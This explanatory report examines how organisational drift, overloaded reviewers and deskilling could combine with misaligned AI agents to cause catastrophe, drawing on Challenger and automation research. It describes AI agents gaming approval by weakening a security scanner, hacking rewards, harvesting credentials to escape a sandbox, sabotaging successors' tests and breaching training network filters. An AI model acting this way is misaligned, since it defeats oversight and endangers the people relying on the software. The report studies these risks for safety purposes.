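# How weakened institutions and misaligned AI agents could combine to cause catastrophe

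## Two explanations of AI catastrophe and how they can combine

Researchers have offered two main explanations of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The first is that an AI system may pursue a goal that nobody meant it to have. The second is that the organisations that build and use AI may cut corners, lose skills and stop checking for problems. The two failures can also combine, and a small but growing literature examines how each could make the other more likely or more harmful.

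In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI system write changes to its software and has a second copy of it check them. For months the changes are good. More arrive each day than the engineers can read, so they start approving changes after reading only the summary and seeing that the automatic tests passed. However, the system learned in training to get its changes approved, which is not quite the same as making the software work. One of its changes makes the company's security scanner examine fewer files, so a recurring warning disappears and later changes go through faster. The second copy raises no objection, and the engineers who once knew that part of the code have not worked on it for a year. A serious flaw later appears in the files that the scanner now skips, and nobody notices it before it reaches the hospitals and banks that run the software.

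This company is fictional, but much of its working routine is real. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the developer's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. By November the share exceeded 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026). An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are added. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is a real improvement, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

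People see much less of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review under 0.01% of internal agent activity. That figure counts only dedicated safety review, not what engineers read while directing their own agents. This everyday reading is also hard to keep up with. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

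Oversight is the ability of people or institutions to notice, understand, stop and correct what an AI system does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers and they begin to approve requests with little scrutiny. People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But AI agents now summarise and filter many of the test results these decisions are based on.

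### The agent account

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to take sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Systems in real use have shown the same pattern. A healthcare screening system studied in 2019 predicted patients' future costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when the Black patients had more chronic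 illness.

The problem remains when a person does the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a model that had to manipulate objects with a claw while a human judged it in real time. The model learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which only made it look successful. This unintended behaviour depended on a weakness in how the human was watching.

The agent account extends such cases to catastrophe in four steps, which Hadshar (2023) sets out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. First, some AI systems become highly capable, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Second, some of these systems acquire misaligned goals, which can happen because the designers specified the wrong objective, as with the boat, or because the system learned a goal that matched the intended one during training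 but differed from it afterwards. Third, some misaligned systems seek power, since money, computing resources and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal. Finally, they gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote the best-known versions of this account. In 2023 Hadshar judged the evidence for it "concerning but inconclusive". At the time, there were many examples of AI systems gaming their objectives, but no public example of one seeking power for misaligned ends. Pistillo and colleagues note that in 2026 misaligned agents attempted to hack government websites and outside companies. It is easier to establish that those agents did something nobody wanted than that they were seeking power in the sense the argument needs.

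The four steps leave out the people and organizations around the agent, such as the manager who gave it access, the reviewer who missed what it was doing, and the competitor whose progress discouraged delay. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) makes a related criticism of the field of AI safety. It argues that the field reduced the danger to a mismatch between a machine's objective and human values, looked for a largely technical remedy, and took an interest in social conditions only where humanity's survival was at stake. This criticism fits the older, more abstract arguments better than recent ones. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, worry about misaligned agents, but commercial competition and overloaded reviewers are central to their argument.

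### The sociotechnical account

A sociotechnical account explains failure by looking at people, organisations, incentives and technology together. The approach owes much to the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely coupled, that serious accidents are a normal product of how they work. Inspecting the parts one at a time will not reveal the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that an organisation can produce a dangerous outcome with no malicious person and no misaligned system, because choices that look reasonable locally interact badly. Developers, managers, operators and regulators may each assume that somebody else has checked. The paper also cautions that Perrow's theory proves nothing about a particular AI deployment until someone has traced the interactions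 in it.

Ordinary software has already caused large losses in this way. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The code had no goals, but it had access to a live market, and the firm's ordinary controls failed.

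*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) contrasts this view directly with the agent account. It argues that warnings about AI have dealt almost exclusively with how powerful or misaligned the systems might become, while the organisations that build them may be prone to drift towards failure however capable the systems are. Organisational drift is the gradual loosening of safety practice through small steps that each seem reasonable. A company could complete every evaluation it has promised and still drift, because the pressures that cause drift also affect how its staff carry out the evaluations. The paper bases its argument on three historical disasters, so the argument's strength depends largely on how closely an AI developer resembles the organisations behind them.

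The weakness of the sociotechnical account is that it treats a misaligned agent like an ordinary faulty machine. Knight Capital's code did not look for gaps in the firm's controls or behave better when somebody was watching. A misaligned agent might do both, and it could repeatedly use any gap that benefited it. Drift may well set in however capable the technology is, but the harm that follows will depend heavily on capability.

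### The links of a hybrid pathway

This report uses "hybrid pathway" as a convenient label for a route to catastrophe in which institutional erosion and a misaligned agent each contribute and at least one worsens the other. Related work uses the term "handoff" for the transfer of AI development from people to agents, and "gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative risk" when the erosion spreads through whole societies.

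The closest match is in Barrett and colleagues' review of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). Google DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The reviewers asked how a model inside the company might still cause severe harm, and they separated two stages. In a "precursor pathway", something weakens the developer's defences. In a "harm-materialisation pathway", a model causes the harm, which is easier if the defences are already weak. A misaligned model can weaken the defences deliberately, or staff can weaken them by relying too heavily on a model that has behaved well.

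The pathway begins with drift, which weakens the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that first use AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and unit tests. When the results are good, the teams give the model more autonomy and supervise it less. Senior engineers hand over their own tasks, and eventually the model writes most of the new software.

Deskilling then weakens the people behind the safeguards. They lose skills, or never acquire them, because a machine does the work that would have given them practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gathers research suggesting that long use of automation reduces the vigilance and critical judgement that reviewers need, and that newcomers may never learn enough to step in when the automation fails. The paper defines oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in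 or override an automated system, and stresses that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. For example, a company can still require human approval when none of its staff understand what they are approving.

Once oversight is weak, nobody corrects the agent that learned to please its approvers, so its misalignment can persist or grow. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent working on AI development could also influence the training of its successors or sabotage the tests meant to expose their flaws.

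The misaligned agent can then exploit the gaps. The narrowed security scanner in the fictional company is based on an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a model makes a code-analysis tool skip certain file paths or slightly lowers the pass mark of a safety test. Either change is small enough that reviewers who trust the model's work could miss it. Months later, the company assesses a more capable model against the weakened standard.

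None of these links is inevitable. A company may drift for years with well-aligned agents and suffer outages rather than sabotage, and attentive reviewers may catch a misaligned agent early. Barrett and colleagues rated drift as highly plausible without robust oversight, and deliberate undermining by a misaligned model as having low to moderate but rising plausibility. These ratings are not measured probabilities but the judgements of six reviewers who each worked about a day a week for three months with little access to DeepMind.

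### Coincidence, enabling and mutual reinforcement

Two failures can occur in the same organisation at the same time without forming a hybrid pathway. A useful test is to ask whether either failure would have been less likely or less harmful without the other.

Sometimes an institution weakens and an AI agent misbehaves at the same time without either problem worsening the other. Suppose a bank's fraud team loses its most experienced staff in the same month that a coding agent in another department starts faking its test results. If the fraud team never had any part in checking code, keeping those staff would not have changed what the agent did, and an honest agent would not have stopped them from leaving. Both problems might even have the same cause, such as a round of cost-cutting, and still not affect each other.

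Enabling runs in one direction, either from the institution to the agent or from the agent to the institution. As an example of the first, Barrett and colleagues imagine a safety researcher who tests an agent in a sandbox, a test environment that should be sealed off, but leaves it with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords and other credentials, sends some of them out, and establishes itself on a machine beyond the company's oversight. The agent did not cause the faulty set-up, and an agent with the same aims would have found it much harder to get out of a properly closed sandbox. As an example of the second, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes teams that gradually adopt an AI system's criteria for good work, including criteria that do not serve the organisation, and so become worse at judging its recommendations.

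In mutual reinforcement, each failure makes the other worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen without any dramatic event. A tired overseer quickly approves an agent's plans if they read fluently. The developer treats those approvals as signs of success and trains the system on them. The system shifts towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop. They infer it from research on automation and on training with human feedback, and do not report having observed the whole loop in a working system.

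The "misalignment cycle" that Pistillo and colleagues describe, also as an illustration, follows a similar pattern. A misaligned agent helps to build its successor and passes on its misalignment, and the more capable successor does the same. On its own, this is a single failure repeated. Institutional failure adds to it because, as agents take over more of the work, they produce more than people can review and the work becomes more abstract, so each inherited flaw is harder to find.

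The type of relation affects what a repair can achieve. Closing the sandbox removes that agent's easiest way out. Sending rested, well-trained reviewers back to the approval queue may achieve less, because the system they review has already learned to write for people who skim. The company would also have to change what it rewards in training.

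## How organisations loosen their own safeguards

Drift begins with pressure to produce more, and it proceeds by steps so small that nobody has to choose to be unsafe. Suppose a software company has a rule that two engineers read every change to its security code. A deadline is close and one of the two is on leave, so a manager accepts a change after a single reading. Nothing goes wrong, which makes the next exception easier to grant, and within a few months a single reading is normal practice. New engineers learn it as the rule. Then somebody proposes that the remaining engineer read only a summary. The team compares this only with current practice, so it seems to save a little time, and nobody notices how far it departs from the original rule.

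A period without incidents misleads people because most safeguards matter only rarely. Suppose a second reader would catch a serious flaw in one change out of 500. A team that drops that reader still has about an 82% chance of getting through its next 100 changes without harm. If it does, it will probably conclude that the second reading was a waste of time.

### Why the steps add up

Small departures from safe practice tend to go in the same direction, rather than cancelling out as some teams become stricter and others relax. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the firm fails economically, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen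 compared these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and together these pressures move work steadily towards the safety boundary.

Backup defences can hide this migration. Breaking one of them has no visible effect, so they decay together unnoticed. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He concluded that an ordinary slip triggers an accident of this kind. If somebody had prevented that slip, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

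*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the drift Rasmussen described. His assumptions are therefore enough to produce drift, but a simulation cannot show whether real firms meet them.

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) explains why a small departure can have large consequences. In what Perrow calls a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to step in. Perrow expected systems with both properties to fail sometimes even when people run them carefully. Drift adds to the danger by using up whatever slack the system had.

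Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) focuses on how departures build on each other over time. One of its cases is the Alaska Airlines crash of January 2000, in which a badly worn screw in the aircraft's tail gave way. The interval between greasings of that screw had grown from a few hundred flight hours in the 1960s to more than 2,500 in 1996, in several steps that each looked moderate compared with the one before.

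These theories mainly describe pressures and structures. Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle examines how competent people look at a warning sign and decide that it is acceptable.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned that the below-freezing temperatures in the forecast might stop the seals from working. They argued against launching, but managers overruled them.

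In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the decision to launch Challenger back over several years, rather than to recklessness on a single night. NASA had declared the shuttle operational after only four flights, and its annual funding from Congress depended partly on keeping to schedule. Engineers found that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, tried to fix the problem and flew again. One fix was a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

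The evidence from later flights was confusing. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so the engineers believed they had solved the problem. When a result fell outside the range they had come to accept, the circumstances were so unusual that they did not expect it to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that it seemed to confirm that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly reclassify a departure from expected performance as normal because no disaster follows. After 24 launches without a loss, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove the next launch was unsafe, and they did not have enough data about cold weather to do it.

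In an account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan says she closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations of NASA's rules and found that all three complied. She had expected to find rule-breaking. For instance, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster had treated NASA's use of waivers as careless, but a waiver was a formal procedure with its own requirements. An auditor checking whether staff had followed the rules would have found little wrong.

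Nobody hid the problem either. NASA's review before each flight had four levels, was open to everyone and encouraged participants to challenge one another. But senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, and those engineers had already concluded that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work conceals how serious a problem is, even when everyone knows about it. NASA's safety office could not correct the error because it could not run its own tests. It also relied on NASA for money and authority, and it lost staff while the number of flights rose. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

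For a decade, the dominant explanation for the decision to launch was groupthink, in which a close group becomes overconfident and dismisses outsiders. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* describes how social scientists applied this idea to Challenger, where the outsiders were the contractor's engineers. The two explanations call for different remedies. If groupthink was to blame, a better-run meeting might have saved the crew. On Vaughan's account, the meeting came too late because the belief that erosion was tolerable was already years old.

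The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 favours Vaughan's explanation. After *Challenger*, NASA replaced the managers it held responsible, rewrote its procedures and promised to put safety before schedule. Seventeen years later, insulating foam struck *Columbia*, and the investigators found that NASA had gradually come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. The second case is not fully independent evidence, though, because Vaughan worked on the staff of the investigation board, which used her study of *Challenger* as its point of comparison.

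### From NASA to AI laboratories

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Emilio Barkett and three co-authors argue that the same process is happening at the companies building the most advanced AI. They identify four mechanisms in the history of *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They then look for each mechanism in AI development, and the support is stronger for some than for others.

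Production pressure is the easiest to establish. AI companies compete for customers and prestige, governments treat AI as a matter of national security, and the companies cite competition when they explain their safety policies. Barkett and his co-authors go further and claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, as the Thiokol engineers did. They offer no record of a release decision as evidence. Three of the four works they cite for this claim were published before 2019, so those works cannot describe how today's laboratories make release decisions.

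Each safe landing gave false assurance and made the next launch easier to approve. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that its next, more capable model is safe. Researchers have often shown that models can pass tests and still behave badly in ways the tests did not cover. This research does not show whether executives actually reason from past success, and outsiders have little evidence on that.

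Barkett and colleagues' evidence of structural secrecy comes largely from safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that products took priority over safety. These accounts deserve weight, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample. Their accounts also differ from what Vaughan found at NASA, where warnings came to seem less serious as they passed up the hierarchy. Several of the researchers believed that their leaders had understood the warnings and chosen other priorities.

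The documentary evidence is clearest for the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies similarly write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. AI never had a strong independent regulator, however, so "erosion" fits this case poorly. Formal oversight has grown recently, as California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

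Barkett and his co-authors concede that their evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, and that it would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest telling the two apart by looking at what prompts changes in safety policy. A company that is learning would change its policy when it gets new information about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen it when competitors get ahead.

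### The laboratories' record

Anthropic has revised its safety policy often enough to allow a first attempt at this test. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

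The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several smaller changes before the company dropped that commitment. In October 2024 the company doubled one of the maximum intervals between full assessments of a model, from three months' worth of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval made teams prioritise frequent testing over other work. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, so that reaching it would prompt further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, so not every change loosened the policy. But the two relaxations fit the pattern Dekker describes, since each came with a sensible reason and each set the baseline for the next revision.

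On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs.

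Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change: its tests could no longer clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put the competitive concern more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

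Barkett's test gives a mixed result. The difficulty of interpreting the tests is new information about safety, but the arguments from competition and politics are what we would expect from drift. The episode otherwise looks unlike *Challenger*, because NASA's engineers did not realise that their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic announced the change, explained it and keeps earlier versions of the policy online. Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May and published a marked-up comparison with each, so anyone can still compare the current rule with the original. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model's knowledge of biology had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, while NASA kept flying until somebody could prove danger. The February change is better described as a deliberate retreat under the kind of pressure Rasmussen identified. Anyone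 who was relying on the commitment can take little comfort from that, because Anthropic retreated from it before the situation it was written for had arrived.

OpenAI mostly tightened its safeguards in 2026. It paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company extended monitoring to all such runs for its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm.

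These measures proved insufficient a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any other use of them with tools. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system with further attacks.

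Tighter rules followed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company ended internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI also used its own models to attack the new defences, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails.

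These pauses count against any claim that AI companies can only loosen their safeguards. But they are weaker evidence against drift than they may appear, because NASA also stopped for obvious dangers. Vaughan gives the example of a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, a kind of problem that always halted flights until engineers had fixed it. NASA drifted on ambiguous, low-level problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An agent that escapes onto the internet is an obvious danger, like the cracked duct. A better test of OpenAI would be how it treated minor irregularities in the months before July, when part of its training went unmonitored, but there is little public information about that.

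The September escape also shows how AI agents differ from shuttles. When a defence decays unnoticed in an ordinary plant, it may be years before chance exposes it. An agent that tries many routes to complete its task can find the gap much sooner, even if it has no hostile aims. Drift could therefore become dangerous much earlier at a company that runs capable agents than at a conventional company, which might survive it for a decade.

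### Objections to the theory of drift

Critics can fairly object that this literature studies organisations that failed. Researchers who looked only at companies that had suffered a disaster would find production pressure and relaxed rules in all of them, but they might find the same in companies that never had one. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they accept that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies across oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalised deviance in every industry. This strengthens the objection because it suggests that drift is common. If nearly every high-risk organisation drifts and few suffer catastrophes, drift alone is a poor predictor of catastrophe, and it matters most when something else is present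 to exploit it.

Hindsight also makes drift harder to identify. Rasmussen observed that workers hardly ever follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by doing so. An investigator who looks for departures from procedure after an accident is therefore bound to find some, and the foam or the O-ring will look like an obvious warning once everyone knows the outcome. Vaughan instead reconstructed what the engineers knew at the time of each flight, and found that the signals were mixed. Her method protects against blaming individuals unfairly, but it does not show how to recognise drift while it is happening. The proposed test of policy revisions is more useful here, because researchers can state in advance what would count against the theory.

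A further objection comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which had few serious accidents despite being complex and hazardous. The researchers credited leaders who put safety first, ample backup systems, constant training and a readiness to let junior staff with the relevant knowledge make urgent decisions. If they were right, organisations can resist drift for long periods.

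In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested this school's theory against Perrow's using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's fitted the evidence better. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour high reliability, but Sagan found a long series of close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that backup systems had sometimes caused the danger, and that units had an interest in playing down their mistakes, which limited what the wider organisation could learn.

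Defenders of the high-reliability school can reply that the officer did stop the aircraft and no weapon went off. The disagreement is partly about whether a near miss is evidence of safety or of danger, the same question NASA's engineers faced with each eroded seal. But AI companies may find it hard to copy the successes this school describes. A carrier crew repeats similar operations thousands of times and learns quickly when something goes wrong, whereas an AI developer changes its main product every few months and may not find out for a long time that a model has behaved badly.

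AI companies employ many people who study these risks and discuss them openly. This seems to be an advantage, but NASA's history suggests that awareness offers limited protection. By 2003 the agency had read a presidential commission's report on the *Challenger* disaster and adopted many of its recommendations, yet it had still come to accept foam strikes on the shuttle.

### What would slow drift

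The most common recommendation is to take safety staff out of the chain of command that decides on releases. The commission on *Challenger* recommended this to NASA, asking for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the projects it was meant to check. The same people therefore remained responsible for cost, schedule and safety. A separate office is of limited use unless it controls its own budget, can run its own tests and can stop a release without the consent of the people who want it.

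Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has clearly reached that standard. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement on each risk report. The board and the trust that oversees the company's public mission must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that competitors already pose. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and outside reviewers may not have a financial stake in the company. But the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. OpenAI has begun to let outsiders work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Working on site addresses the weakness of NASA's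 outside panel, which visited too rarely. But outsiders who work closely with a company for years may come to share its assumptions, as happened between Boeing and its regulator.

Changing who carries the burden of proof would also help. Barkett and colleagues propose that a model should advance from one release stage to the next only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that a record of uneventful releases should not count. They would also have managers answer every safety objection in writing and send it to someone outside the release chain. As an example for incident investigation, they cite the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full.

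Rasmussen was sceptical of just adding a larger safety margin, because people under pressure adapt to the margin and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise working near it. An AI company could do this by recording how many exceptions it grants to each safety rule and what share of its training runs it monitors. It could then compare both figures with the original rule instead of with last quarter's practice. It could also plant known flaws in the work its reviewers check, then count how many they find.

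## How reliance on AI weakens the people who check it

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers had automated whatever they could and left operators with these two tasks.

Taking over from a machine is harder than doing the same work every day. People keep a skill by using it, and someone who controls a process by hand also knows how it has behaved over the past few hours. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the machine must work out what the process is doing during an emergency.

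Suppose a software engineer used to deal with 200 faults a year, five of them serious. An AI agent now fixes the 195 routine ones. The engineer still has to handle the serious ones, but she no longer does the routine work that taught her how the system normally behaves. If the agent improves and leaves her one serious fault every two years, she will be even less prepared for it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

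Reliance on AI can weaken reviewers in four ways. Experienced people lose skills they no longer use, and newcomers never acquire them. Attention lapses during long spells of monitoring. Reviewers also defer to the machine when they could have judged for themselves. Losing a skill usually takes months or years, but an expert can defer to a machine on the first day. These problems also need different remedies, because a well-rested reviewer may still lack the skill to spot a flaw, and even a skilled reviewer may not look for one.

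### Skills that fade from disuse

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very serious.

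The study does not prove that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the system, and the four centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that doctors have practised thousands of times. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but have lost the habit of searching the whole screen for one. A habit is probably easier to restore than a skill, but patients are no safer until the habit returns.

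Some skills fade faster than others when people stop practising them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewing an agent's work is closer to these mental tasks than to moving the controls, so it may be one of the skills that fade faster.

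The evidence on software engineers is more anecdotal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code. People can misjudge their own decline, and 12 interviews are too few to show how common such decline is.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Their example of a harmless loss is somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A similar test works for oversight. It matters little if an engineer forgets the exact syntax of a programming language, because a machine can supply it and an error will usually be obvious. The loss is serious if the engineer can no longer tell whether a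 security check does what its description claims, because the review has little value without that skill.

### Newcomers who never learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers were asked to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half were given an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Engineers with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

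Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code or answer conceptual questions scored 65% or more. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The experiment also covered only one session, with a quiz immediately afterward. It cannot show whether the gap would close after a year on the job, or whether it would be wider with today's agents, which leave the user much less to do.

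Newcomers also need jobs to learn from. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. If companies are hiring fewer junior staff, fewer people will get the experience they need to become competent reviewers. However, Anthropic's customers may not be typical, and AI is only one possible reason for the reduced hiring.

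The damage would take years to appear. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. An AI company in 2026 still employs many engineers who learned to program without agents, so its reviews may work well for now, which could mislead people about how well they will work once those engineers have left. Experienced staff can also come to rely on agents much as beginners do. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a veteran developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

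### Attention during long monitoring

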